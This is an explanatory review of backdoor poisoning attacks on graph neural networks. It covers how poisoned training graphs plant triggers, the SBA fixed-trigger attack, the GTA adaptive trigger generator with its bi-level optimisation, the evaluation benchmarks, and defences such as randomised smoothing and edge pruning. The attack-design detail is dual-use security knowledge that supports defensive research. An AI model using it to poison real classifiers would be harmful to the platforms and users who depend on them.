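# Backdoor poisoning attacks on graph neural networks for node classification: trigger design and attacks with several target categories

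## How a graph neural network classifies nodes and how a poisoned graph plants a backdoor

A backdoor attack on a graph neural network (GNN) tampers with the training data so that the finished classifier works normally until the attacker activates a hidden rule. The data is a graph, which consists of nodes, such as users or scientific papers, and the edges between them, such as friendships or citations. Before training, the attacker attaches small groups of fake nodes, called triggers, to some of the real nodes and gives those real nodes a false label. The trained classifier then associates the trigger with the false label. When the attacker attaches a trigger to another node, the classifier puts that node in the category the attacker chose, called the target category. Researchers have studied such attacks since 2020.

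### Classifying a node from its neighbours

Each node in these graphs has a list of numbers called its features. For a scientific paper, they might record which words appear in the text. Node classification assigns each node to one of a fixed set of categories, and usually only a few nodes have a known category, or label. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on 20 labelled papers per category. Pubmed, a citation graph of 19,717 papers in three categories, therefore had 60 training labels, covering 0.3% of the nodes. Training also used the features and citation links of all the other papers, which is why the task is called semi-supervised classification.

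A GNN uses the edges through message passing. In each layer, the network combines every node's current vector with those of its neighbours and applies a learned transformation to produce the node's new vector, or representation. After one layer, the representation depends on the node's direct neighbours, and after two layers it also depends on their neighbours. This helps because many real graphs show homophily, meaning that connected nodes tend to have similar features or categories. For example, papers mostly cite papers on related subjects.

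Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) is the standard example. One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Row $v$ of $H^{(l)}$ is the representation of node $v$ at layer $l$, and $H^{(0)}$ holds the raw features. The matrix $\tilde{A}$ has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes, and also on the diagonal, so that each node counts as its own neighbour. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds the row sums of $\tilde{A}$, $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer outputs a probability for each category. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct category, summed over the labelled nodes only.

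In the formula, neighbour $u$ contributes to node $v$ with weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_v \tilde{d}_u}$, where $\tilde{d}$ is a node's number of edges plus one. Neighbours with few edges therefore count for more. A fake node whose only edge leads to $v$ has twice the weight of a neighbour with seven edges, which slightly helps an attacker who attaches fake nodes.

Kipf and Welling's experiments used the transductive setting, in which the nodes to be classified are in the graph during training but have no labels. Attack research mostly uses the inductive setting, in which the test nodes join the graph only after training. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017) designed a GNN for this setting in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, with new Reddit posts and new YouTube users among their examples. Their model learns a rule for combining the features in a neighbourhood instead of a separate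 vector for each node, so the same rule applies to nodes added later. One version averages a node's vector with those of its neighbours, which is similar to the GCN layer but easier to work with by hand.

The inductive setting makes the attack harder in one respect, because the attacker cannot tune a trigger to a node that may not exist yet.

### Poison, train, activate

Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, a survey of the field, divide the attack into three steps.

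The attacker first chooses a small number of training nodes to poison, within a limit called the poisoning budget. The attacker then labels each of these nodes with the target category and attaches a trigger to it, commonly made of three nodes. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) takes the poisoned nodes from the unlabelled part of the graph, so the attacker adds labels without changing existing ones. In the paper's largest graph, the attack poisons 160 of 169,343 nodes.

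Then the victim, meaning whoever owns the classifier, trains it in the ordinary way. If $V_L$ is the set of honestly labelled nodes, $V_P$ the set of poisoned nodes, and $\tilde{v}_i$ stands for node $v_i$ with its trigger attached, training minimises

$$\sum_{v_i \in V_L} \ell\left(f(v_i),\, y_i\right) \;+\; \sum_{v_i \in V_P} \ell\left(f(\tilde{v}_i),\, y_t\right)$$

where $f$ is the model, $\ell$ the loss, $y_i$ the true category and $y_t$ the target category. The victim has no way to tell the two sums apart, since both consist of labelled nodes. The poisoned nodes may have little in common apart from their triggers, and so the cheapest way to fit their labels is to treat the trigger as evidence for the target category.

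After training, the attacker attaches a trigger to a new node (the attacked node), and the model assigns that node to the target category. The model still classifies nodes without a trigger normally. The attacker can use the same trigger for every node or have a small neural network generate a different one for each. The attacker usually optimises this network against a stand-in model that is being trained on the triggers at the same time (bi-level optimisation).

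An evasion attack, by contrast, leaves training alone and looks for changes to the graph that make a finished model misclassify a given node. Dai and colleagues object that many graph attacks compute the best edges to add or delete separately for every target, which takes computation that grows with the square of the number of nodes. A backdoor needs more preparation, but attacking each new node afterwards takes almost no computation. They compared their backdoor with two evasion attacks that inject fake nodes, on a citation graph and against a GCN that discards suspicious edges. The evasion attacks succeeded on about 66% of nodes and the backdoor on 94%. The gap is substantial, but an attacker who can tamper with both training and testing should do better than one who can tamper only with testing.

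Other poisoning attacks alter the training graph to lower the model's accuracy, and an owner who tests the model on held-out data has a fair chance of noticing the drop. A backdoor attack aims to leave that accuracy unchanged, so the model will tend to pass the same test.

### What poisoned training buys the attacker

A small example shows why it matters that the model trains on the triggers. A node has $d$ neighbours, and the node and its neighbours each have a single feature equal to $-1$. The model has one layer, which averages the node's feature with those of its neighbours. It assigns the node to the target category if the average is positive and to the other category if it is negative. Without a trigger, the node scores $-1$.

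Now link three trigger nodes with feature $t$ directly to it. The prediction flips if

$$\frac{-(1+d) + 3t}{4+d} > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad t > \frac{1+d}{3}$$

$t$ must exceed 1 with two neighbours and 7 with twenty. The real neighbours outweigh the fake ones unless the fake ones have extreme features with the opposite sign to everything around them. This is the evasion case, where the weights are already fixed when the attacker acts.

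Suppose instead that every node has a second feature, which is zero on all clean nodes and which the model multiplies by a learned weight $w$ before adding it to the first. Give the trigger nodes the features $(-1, s)$, with $s$ positive. In the first feature they are now identical to the node they are attached to, and the first average stays at $-1$ however many of them there are. The second average is $3s/(4+d)$, so the prediction flips if

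$$-1 + \frac{3sw}{4+d} > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad w > \frac{4+d}{3s}$$

For $s = 1$ this means $w$ above 2 when $d$ is 2, and above 8 when $d$ is 20. On a clean graph, $w$ affects no prediction, so training leaves it at its initial value. On a poisoned graph, the second feature separates the poisoned nodes from ordinary ones, and since the poisoned nodes carry the target label, each of them pushes $w$ up. Clean nodes don't push it back down because their second feature is zero. For the same reason, a large $w$ doesn't change any clean prediction. The attack therefore puts the extreme number in the model's weights rather than in the graph, where someone might see it.

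The disguise is incomplete because $s$ remains visible. Similarity between nodes is often measured by the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and $-1$ for opposite ones. The cosine between trigger and host is $-1$ in the one-feature attack. With two features it is $1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$, or about 0.71 for $s = 1$ and 0.97 for $s = 0.25$. Reducing $s$ from 1 to 0.25 therefore helps the trigger blend in, but it also raises the weight needed for a node with two neighbours from 2 to 8, which takes more poisoned nodes or longer training to reach.

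In real graphs, few features are zero on every clean node, so a weight that helps the trigger work may also change some predictions for clean nodes. The trigger may also connect to its host by a single edge, in which case its other nodes affect the host only in the second layer. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that DPGBA, a 2024 attack, learned to attach its three-node triggers by one edge on one citation graph and by three edges on another.

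The basic point about influence does seem to carry over. With $k$ trigger nodes instead of three, $w$ must exceed $(1+d+k)/(ks)$ in the example. For $d = 2$ and $s = 1$, that threshold is 4 with one trigger node, 2 with three and 1.6 with five, so each extra node helps less than the one before. Yang, Tang and colleagues varied the size of DPGBA's triggers on a small citation graph with ten poisoned nodes. The attack succeeded on 75% of nodes with one trigger node, 92% with three and 97% with five. Over the same range, accuracy on ordinary nodes fell from 83.0% to 79.3%, a drop that does not occur in the toy example.

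Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, give a general form of the condition, as a step towards a defence called CoGBD. They consider a GNN without nonlinear functions, in which category $c$ has a weight vector $\mathbf{w}_c$ and its score for node $v$ is the inner product of $\mathbf{w}_c$ with the representation $h_v$. Let $p_{v,c}$ be the probability the model gives to category $c$, and let $\Delta h_v$ be the change that the trigger causes in $h_v$. For a small change, the loss on the target category can fall only if

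$$\left\langle \mathbf{w}_{y_t} - \bar{\mathbf{w}}_v,\; \Delta h_v \right\rangle > 0, \qquad \bar{\mathbf{w}}_v = \sum_c p_{v,c}\,\mathbf{w}_c$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to $h_v$ is $\bar{\mathbf{w}}_v - \mathbf{w}_{y_t}$. To first order, the loss changes by the inner product of this gradient with $\Delta h_v$, which must be negative for the loss to fall. Because the cross-entropy loss is convex in $h_v$ for a linear classifier, this condition is necessary for changes of any size. The trigger must therefore raise the target category's score by more than it raises the average score of all categories, weighted by their current probabilities.

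In the two-feature example, the target category has weights $(1, w)$, the other category can have $(0, 0)$, and the trigger shifts the representation by $(0,\, 3s/(4+d))$. The condition then holds whenever $w$ is above zero, which is much weaker than what a flip requires. With $d = 2$, $s = 1$ and $w = 0.5$, the trigger raises the score from $-1$ to $-0.75$ and the prediction stays the same. An attacker can therefore use alignment to choose the direction of the shift and the averaging example to work out how large it must be. An attack with several target categories also needs a different shift for each, since one shift of one node can produce only one prediction.

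### What the attacker can see and do

Papers in this field mostly share one set of assumptions about the attacker, known as the threat model. In Dai and colleagues' version, the attacker sees the training graph but knows nothing about the victim's model, including its architecture. Before training, the attacker can attach triggers and labels to a limited number of nodes. After training, the attacker can attach triggers to the nodes under attack. Pan and colleagues call this a grey-box attack, while *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ma and Dai, 2026) uses "black-box" for an attacker who knows just as little about the model, so readers can learn little from the label alone.

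The assumption that the attacker does not know the target model is the easiest to accept, because it limits the attacker. Attackers usually design triggers on a surrogate, a GNN of their own, and hope the triggers also work on the target model. Dai and colleagues used a two-layer GCN as the surrogate and then used the resulting triggers to attack three different architectures.

Whether an attacker could plausibly see the training graph depends on whose graph it is. *Trojaning the Alignment* (2026) points out that graph datasets are typically public or maintained by a community, and *Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs* (2026) adds that some of the labels may be public too. Citation graphs fit this description well, but a social platform's internal record of who is connected to whom does not. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph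 Triggers* (2025) assumes the attacker has only a small part of the training data.

The standard example of attaching nodes is a social network with fake accounts. Dai and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot change the links between existing users, because the attacker does not control those users, but can register new accounts and connect them to those users. That seems right, but *Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs* objects that a new edge may need special permissions or other users' cooperation, or may be visible to everyone at once. If a platform requires both sides to accept a connection, every poisoned user has to accept the fake accounts. *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025), on graphs with several kinds of nodes, avoids this problem during training by assuming the attacker is a malicious data supplier to a victim who combines data from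 many sources.

The papers disagree about whether an attacker can control labels, and they argue from almost the same example. Dai and colleagues consider the detection of malicious users, where many labels come from user reports, and conclude that an attacker could easily assign false ones. Zhang and colleagues answer that experts working for the dataset's owner often do the labelling, and that Twitter kept its fake-account labels in a well-protected internal system. *Trojaning the Alignment* also has the victim assign the labels. Both views can be right about different systems. But even where reports become labels, false reports can only get honest users marked as malicious, while most owners of fake accounts would want malicious accounts marked as honest. Because of the doubt about whether attackers can control labels, a separate line of attacks leaves them unchanged.

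Attaching nodes at test time requires less of the attacker. In *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack*, the attacker at that stage has only the powers of a regular user, who can create accounts, edit their profiles and make connections. For citation graphs, *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (2025) suggests publishing dummy papers that cite the paper under attack. These scenarios don't address the difficulty of giving the attached nodes the right features. The trigger generator of Dai and colleagues rounds its edges to 0 or 1 but produces features as real numbers, and where features represent the words in a document, an attacker would have to write a document that yields the right ones.

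All of these scenarios are hypothetical, not reports of attacks on systems in use. Dai and colleagues argue for the fake-account example but did not try it on a platform, and the dummy papers are only a suggestion. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes how a compromised training company could plant a backdoor in a recommendation system, so that users receive false or harmful content. The experiments show what an attacker with the stated powers can do to a benchmark, but how many real attackers have those powers remains a matter of argument.

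### Success rate, clean accuracy and the benchmark graphs

Two numbers describe the outcome of an attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked nodes that the model assigns to the target category. Yang, Tang and colleagues exclude nodes that already belong to the target category, which is sensible because a trigger with no effect would otherwise still score above zero. When an attack has several target categories, the ASR is an average over them. Clean accuracy is the share of nodes without a trigger that the backdoored model classifies correctly. It is most informative when compared with the accuracy of the same kind of model trained on an unpoisoned graph.

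Dai and colleagues use a typical protocol. They hide 20% of the nodes from training, attach triggers to half of these to measure the ASR, and keep the other half clean to measure clean accuracy. Labelled nodes make up 10% of the graph. The target category is always category 0, and the triggers have at most three nodes. They average the results over 15 runs, five on each of three victim architectures.

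The four benchmark graphs used by Dai and colleagues recur in most of the later work. Cora, the smallest, is a citation graph of 2,708 scientific papers, each belonging to one of seven subfields of AI. *A Practical Tutorial on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) compares its standing to that of MNIST, the set of handwritten digits on which many image classifiers were first tested. Pubmed and OGB-arxiv are also citation graphs, while Flickr links images that share certain properties. The table below gives the graph sizes that Dai and colleagues report and, in the last column, the accuracy they measured with no attack and no defence.

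| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Features per node | Categories | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,443 | 7 | 83.1% |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 | 84.9% |
| Flickr | 89,250 | 899,756 | 500 | 7 | 46.4% |
| OGB-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 128 | 40 | 65.5% |

Kipf and Welling give Cora 1,433 features, so the 1,443 in the attack papers is probably a copying error repeated from paper to paper. Yang, Tang and colleagues list about twice as many edges for the three citation graphs, presumably because they count each edge in both directions.

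The last column shows that an untouched model misclassifies more than half of the nodes on Flickr, so a backdoored model that "behaves normally" there is still a poor classifier. The number of categories also affects how to read later results, because an attack on several target categories has at most three to keep apart on Pubmed and up to forty on OGB-arxiv. Results on Pubmed therefore show little about how such an attack can fail.

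Papers use different poisoning budgets on the same graphs. Dai and colleagues poison 10 nodes on Cora, 40 on Pubmed, 80 on Flickr and 160 on OGB-arxiv, while Pan and colleagues poison 40, 160, 160 and 565. ASRs from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same attack on the same graph.

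## Fixed triggers, 2020 and 2021

The first graph backdoors used a fixed trigger, a pattern that the attacker chooses in advance and inserts unchanged each time. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021), which first circulated in 2020, introduced the idea. Later papers call the attack SBA, for subgraph-based backdoor attack. SBA targets graph classification, where a model gives one label to an entire graph, and other researchers later adapted it to node classification.

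### A random subgraph as the trigger

Two of the three datasets in the original experiments concern fraud. In one, each graph shows a Twitter user with their followers and followees and the links among them, and the classifier predicts whether the user is fake. In the other, each graph shows a Bitcoin transaction and the transactions that exchange money with it. In the third dataset, COLLAB, each graph shows a researcher's network of collaborators, and the classifier predicts which of three fields of physics the researcher works in. The only feature of each node is its degree, or number of edges.

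The trigger is a small graph of $t$ nodes. To insert it, the attacker picks $t$ existing nodes in a graph at random and replaces the connections among them with those of the trigger. The attacker does this to a fraction of the training graphs, gives them the target label, and later inserts the same trigger into the graphs under attack.

If the trigger has $e$ edges, its density is

$$\rho = \frac{2e}{t(t-1)}$$

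which is the share of node pairs that an edge connects. A trigger with every possible edge would be distinctive, but a defender could search for it. Zhang, Jia and colleagues therefore used the Erdős–Rényi model, which joins each pair of nodes independently with probability $\rho$. By default they set $\rho$ to 0.8, made the trigger 20% as large as the average graph, and poisoned 5% of the training graphs. On Twitter, where graphs average 63 nodes, this means a trigger with 13 nodes and about 62 edges, in roughly 49 of 987 training graphs.

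They also measured how often graphs from other categories received the target label when the trigger was missing from the training data, the test data or both.

| Graphs that contain the trigger | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 19% | 25% |
| Training graphs only | 45% | 28% | 37% |
| Test graphs only | 51% | 24% | 52% |
| Training and test graphs | 78% | 82% | 75% |

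The trigger succeeds 75% of the time on COLLAB, but it also succeeds 52% of the time against a model with no backdoor. Poisoning therefore adds only 23 percentage points, compared with 58 on Twitter. Accuracy on clean graphs fell by two or three points on each dataset.

The attack works better when the trigger differs from the graph around it. Triggers generated with two other random-graph models, which produce subgraphs closer to natural ones, had lower success rates. Zhang, Jia and colleagues also deleted edges from the Twitter graphs to vary their density. With a trigger density of 0.3, the success rate dipped when the graphs had the same density.

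On Twitter, the attack worked almost as well when each poisoned or attacked graph received a new random subgraph of the same size and density. The ASR was 81%, against 82% for the fixed trigger. Zhang, Jia and colleagues suggest that the random triggers may often have been the same graph with the nodes in a different order. That seems unlikely, since 13 nodes and 62 edges can form millions of distinct structures. The model more likely learned something the triggers share, such as an unusually dense patch and its effect on node degrees.

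### A defence based on majority voting

The same paper tested a defence based on randomised smoothing, which classifies many random variants of an input and takes a vote. The defender keeps a random 10% of all pairs of nodes, connected or not, removes any edges between the other pairs, and uses the GNN to classify the thinned graph. The defender repeats this 100 times and chooses the most frequent label. If the trigger is small, most of the thinned graphs contain no part of it.

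This gives a guarantee, known as a certificate. Let $p$ be the probability that a thinned graph receives the winning label, and let $q$ be the probability that the sample misses all $R$ pairs that the trigger may have changed. The trigger can influence only the remaining share of votes, $1-q$. The winning label therefore keeps a probability of at least $p-(1-q)$, which is a majority if

$$q = \binom{s-R}{z}\bigg/\binom{s}{z} \;>\; 1.5 - p$$

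where $z$ is the number of pairs kept.

A trigger with $T$ nodes changes at most $T(T-1)/2$ pairs. When the defender keeps 10% of the pairs, $q$ is about $0.9^R$, which drops below one half at $R = 7$. Even with a unanimous vote ($p = 1$), the guarantee therefore covers only six changed pairs, or a trigger of four nodes, however large the graph is. The default Twitter trigger has 13 nodes and 78 pairs. Consistent with this limit, the certified trigger size was below 10% of the average graph size on every Twitter test graph.

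In practice the defence did better than its guarantee against the default Twitter trigger, cutting the ASR by 39 points while lowering accuracy by two. But against a trigger 30% as large as the average graph, it cut the ASR by less than one point. The defence also required the GNN to train on thinned graphs. Without that step, the smoothed classifier's accuracy was 48% even with clean training data, and with poisoned data the ASR was 97%.

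Searching for dense subgraphs worked worse. Zhang, Jia and colleagues gave the search method the trigger's true size, but it found only 5% of the triggers on Twitter, and the ASR stayed at 77%.

### Choosing where the trigger goes

Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack of Graph Neural Networks Based on Subgraph Trigger*, objected that existing attacks used a single trigger shape and chose its position at random. They also attacked whole graphs, but they put the trigger on the most central nodes. Their score for node $i$ is

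$$\text{DCC}(i) = k\,\text{DC}(i) + (1-k)\,\text{CC}(i)$$

Degree centrality (DC) counts a node's neighbours. Closeness centrality (CC) is high when the node is a short distance from the others. Both are on a common scale, and $k$ sets their relative weight in the node's score. The four nodes with the highest scores receive the trigger's connections and features.

The attack succeeded 97.1% of the time on the most central nodes, 94.2% on random nodes and 88.4% on the least central ones. These rates match 67, 65 and 61 successes out of 69 test graphs, so central placement beat random placement by two graphs, which is too few to establish an advantage.

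Zhang, Jia and colleagues had found the opposite on Twitter. Their ASR was 82% with random placement, 68% on the nodes with the highest degree and 28% on the most densely connected group. On Bitcoin and COLLAB, placement made little difference. The Twitter result may be due to a dense trigger changing little when it replaces an already dense part of the graph. The Twitter graphs have an average density of 0.52, compared with 0.03 for the dataset that appears to underlie Sheng and colleagues' comparison. *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) also studied trigger placement, using GNNExplainer, which identifies the parts of a graph that a prediction depends on.

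Sheng and colleagues also varied the trigger by keeping about 80% of its edges, chosen at random, in some of the graphs. This did not reduce the ASR on any of their three datasets. They argue that varied triggers are harder to detect, but they did not test this against a detector.

### From whole graphs to single nodes

Node classification uses one large graph, and the attacker usually adds nodes instead of rewiring existing ones. The attacker must also supply features for the added nodes, which the original attack did not require. Dai and colleagues describe two versions of SBA for this setting, both with random edges inside the trigger. SBA-Samp copies the features of randomly chosen nodes in the training graph. SBA-Gen draws features from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and variance of real nodes' features.

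A trigger of three nodes has only four possible shapes, with zero, one, two or three edges, and all of them are common in real graphs, so the model has to recognise the trigger mostly by its node features. SBA-Samp uses the features of ordinary nodes. Many clean nodes have similar neighbours and correct labels, which weakens the association that the attacker wants the model to learn. SBA-Gen can produce combinations of feature values that no real node has, which may be why it usually does better. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (2024), the paper that introduced DPGBA, found that SBA's triggers did not register as outliers but had a low ASR.

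A fixed trigger also does not adapt to the node it is attached to. In the earlier averaging example, three trigger nodes with a second feature of $s$ flip the prediction of a node with $d$ neighbours if $3sw/(4+d) > 1$. Suppose training has raised the weight $w$ to 3. A trigger with $s = 1$ then works only on nodes with up to four neighbours. Flipping the prediction of a node with twenty neighbours requires $s > 2.67$, while a node with two neighbours requires only $s > 0.67$.

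An attacker with one trigger must either miss the well-connected nodes or use a stronger trigger than the other nodes need. The cosine similarity between the trigger and its host is 0.35 at $s = 2.7$, but would be 0.82 at $s = 0.7$, which is enough for the node with two neighbours. The strength needed also depends on the host's own features, because a node that clearly belongs to its category needs a stronger trigger to change its classification.

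The mismatch also makes the trigger easier to find. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* points out that fixed triggers can violate homophily by differing from their neighbours in the attacked graph. In Dai and colleagues' tests on OGB-arxiv with 2,400 poisoned nodes, cutting the edges between the least similar nodes reduced SBA-Gen's attack success rate from 70.8% to 31.2%.

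A defender could also find a fixed trigger by searching for duplicate feature vectors, because an attacker who attaches the same three nodes to 2,400 hosts leaves 2,400 copies of each node's feature vector in the training graph. The whole-graph experiments suggest that varying the trigger somewhat would do little harm to the attack, but most of the variation in a three-node trigger would have to be in the features.

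Dai and colleagues also tested Sheng and colleagues' method on single nodes, using centrality to choose which nodes to poison. On Pubmed it reached an ASR of 55.1% against a GCN, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points, compared with 26.4% for SBA-Samp and 28.8% for SBA-Gen. When Dai and colleagues cut dissimilar edges and discarded the labels of the nodes involved, the ASRs of all three attacks fell to between 21% and 23%. A trigger with no effect would probably score about the same on Pubmed, because some of the attacked nodes already belong to the target category. If so, the two SBA variants added only a few points.

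### How many nodes a fixed trigger needs

Dai and colleagues varied the poisoning budget on OGB-arxiv, using three-node triggers and GraphSAGE, the architecture of Hamilton and colleagues, as the victim model.

| Poisoned nodes | 80 | 240 | 400 | 800 | 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA-Samp | 0.06% | 1.7% | 10.8% | 34.5% | 75.5% |
| SBA-Gen | 0.08% | 18.1% | 32.1% | 54.3% | 85.9% |

Fixed triggers can therefore work on a large graph, but they need many poisoned nodes. The largest budget, 2,400 nodes, is only 1.4% of all nodes but supplies about one in eight of the labels used for training, because just 10% of the nodes (about 16,900) have honest labels. The attacker's labels are also all for the same category, while the honest labels average about 420 per category. GTA, an attack that learns its triggers, reached 37.4% with only 80 poisoned nodes.

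The exact values are somewhat uncertain. In another table for the same graph, the same budget of 2,400 and supposedly the same settings, Dai and colleagues report 61.0% for SBA-Samp and 70.8% for SBA-Gen. Both figures are about 15 points lower than in the budget experiment, and the paper does not explain why. The results also depend on the victim model. With 160 poisoned nodes, SBA-Gen averaged 1.8% against a GCN and 25.8% against a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The standard deviation for the GAT was 20.3 points.

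### The conflicting results on Flickr

SBA is still considered a weak attack, and *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* describes its success as limited. But Yang, Tang and colleagues obtained a very different result on one graph when they used SBA in 2026 to test their defence PRAETORIAN. The table shows each ASR without a defence, with the number of poisoned nodes in brackets.

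| Graph | SBA-Samp, Dai and colleagues | SBA-Gen, Dai and colleagues | SBA, Yang, Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 34.9% (10) | 42.5% (10) | 49.8% (10) |
| Pubmed | 30.4% (40) | 32.0% (40) | 28.6% (40) |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.7% (160) | 11.3% (160) | 47.3% (565) |
| Flickr | 0.0% (80) | 0.0% (80) | 90.0% (160) |

The results for Cora and Pubmed are fairly close. On OGB-arxiv, the budget explains most of the gap, since interpolating in the budget experiment gives SBA-Gen about 41% at 565 nodes. Flickr also shows a gap, but the budget does not explain most of it.

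The doubled budget does not explain the difference in results, because *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* also poisoned 160 nodes on Flickr and both SBA variants again scored 0.00%. The victim model does not explain it either, at least by itself. Yang, Tang and colleagues used a two-layer GCN, but Dai and colleagues got 0% against each of their three architectures, including a GCN. The scoring rule is not the explanation either, because leaving out nodes that already belong to the target category can't turn a failed attack into a 90% success.

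Tuning could have contributed. Yang, Tang and colleagues tuned each attack to be strong before applying any defence. Dai and colleagues also tuned every attack, using validation data, though SBA has few settings to tune apart from the trigger's density and features.

The most likely remaining explanation is how the trigger was constructed. Yang, Tang and colleagues describe a random subgraph whose nodes have "random features", but they don't give the distribution. If these feature values were far larger than those of real Flickr nodes, the trigger would be much stronger than either of Dai and colleagues' versions.

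Their defence results count against this explanation. Removing outliers before training left SBA's ASR on Flickr at 88.1%, and cutting edges between dissimilar nodes left it at 89.4%, while the same two defences reduced GTA's to zero. Evidently, neither method flagged SBA's triggers as unusual. If both attacks had the same target category, the zeros for GTA also make it unlikely that the model was assigning most Flickr nodes to that category anyway.

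The difference may come from how many edges join the trigger to its host, or from some other detail of the code. Running both constructions in the same code on Flickr, with 160 poisoned nodes and the same target category, would narrow down the cause. Until someone does this, a new attack beating SBA by 90 points or more on Flickr is poor evidence that fixed triggers cannot work there.

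## The first adaptive trigger generator, 2021

A fixed trigger has to be strong enough to change the model's prediction for the most resistant node the attacker targets. Xi, Pang and colleagues proposed training a neural network to produce a different trigger for each host in *Graph Backdoor* (2020). They called the attack GTA, for Graph Trojaning Attack, and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2021.

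In the original version of GTA, the attacker takes a pre-trained GNN, changes its weights to plant the backdoor, and publishes it. A user then adds a classifier on top and fine-tunes the combination. The attacker doesn't know the classifier but has a small sample of data from the user's task, 1% by default. Most later results reported for GTA come from a different version, in which the attacker poisons the training data and doesn't alter the victim's model directly.

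### From a host to a trigger

The generator starts from the subgraph $g$ that the trigger will replace. A graph attention network computes an encoding $z_i$ for each node $i$ in $g$ by averaging over the node's neighbours, weighted by learned importance. The encoding therefore reflects the node's surroundings as well as its own features.

Two further networks turn these encodings into a trigger with the same number of nodes as $g$. One decides the edges and the other the features:

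$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos\left(W_c z_i,\, W_c z_j\right) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \tilde{X}_i = \sigma\left(W_f z_i + b_f\right)$$

Training adjusts $W_c$, $W_f$ and $b_f$, which together form the generator's parameters $\omega$.

Suppose three nodes have the encodings $(1, 0)$, $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0, 1)$, and $W_c$ leaves them unchanged. The cosine is 0.8 between the first and second nodes, 0.6 between the second and third, and 0 between the first and third, so the trigger is a chain. If training changes $W_c$ to halve the second coordinate, the cosine of 0.6 falls to 0.35 and that edge disappears. The same weights can produce a triangle for a host with different encodings.

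Because of the threshold, a tiny change in $W_c$ usually changes no edge, so the gradient is usually zero and gradient descent can't improve $W_c$. The later generator of Dai and colleagues avoids this by building the trigger with rounded edges but computing the gradients with the unrounded values.

When the task is to classify whole graphs, GTA also has to choose $g$. Its mixing function looks for the subgraph that needs the fewest edge additions or deletions to become the trigger, because a small change is harder to notice. Even deciding whether a graph contains an exact copy of the trigger is NP-hard, so the search builds a match one node at a time and abandons it once it is worse than the best one found so far.

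The trigger and the best subgraph for it to replace depend on each other, so GTA finds them iteratively. It starts with a random subgraph, generates a trigger for it, finds the subgraph closest to that trigger, and repeats for up to three rounds by default. In node classification, the attacker picks the subgraph $g$ directly and needs no mixing function.

### The bi-level problem

The generator and the model also depend on each other. A good trigger is one that works on the trained model, but the trained model depends on the triggers. Xi and colleagues wrote this as one optimisation problem inside another:

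$$\min_{\omega}\; \ell_{\text{atk}}\left(\theta^*(\omega),\, \omega\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \ell_{\text{ret}}(\theta, \omega)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the GNN's weights. The attack loss $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ measures how far the representations of triggered graphs are from those of graphs in the target category. The retention loss $\ell_{\text{ret}}$ measures how far the tampered GNN's representations of clean graphs are from the original GNN's. Both losses use representations because the attacker doesn't know the final classifier.

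As written, this inner problem can't plant a backdoor. The retention loss is computed only on clean graphs and is already zero for the original GNN. If training starts from that GNN, the weights don't change, and the generator only searches for weaknesses in a clean model. The experiments evidently used a different procedure, because taking more inner steps per outer step lowered the ASR, and inner steps that left the weights unchanged would have had no effect. Conference slides by Xi and colleagues describe the inner level as training the GNN on a set that includes triggered graphs, which would allow it to plant a backdoor.

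Dai and colleagues state the poisoning version explicitly. Without the extra term they add to make triggers resemble their hosts, it is

$$\min_{\omega} \sum_{v_i \in V} \ell\left(f_{\theta^*(\omega)}(\tilde{v}_i),\, y_t\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{v_i \in V_L} \ell\left(f_\theta(v_i),\, y_i\right) + \sum_{v_i \in V_P} \ell\left(f_\theta(\tilde{v}_i),\, y_t\right)$$

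The inner level trains the attacker's surrogate on the poisoned graph with the victim's training loss, because the victim model is unknown. The outer level adjusts the generator so that the surrogate classifies triggered nodes as the target category. The outer loss sums over all nodes in the training graph, not only the poisoned ones, because the triggers must also work on nodes the attacker hasn't seen yet.

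### Alternating updates

An exact solution would require retraining the surrogate after every change to the generator. Dai and colleagues instead train the surrogate for five steps with the generator fixed, then update the generator once with the surrogate fixed, and repeat until the process converges.

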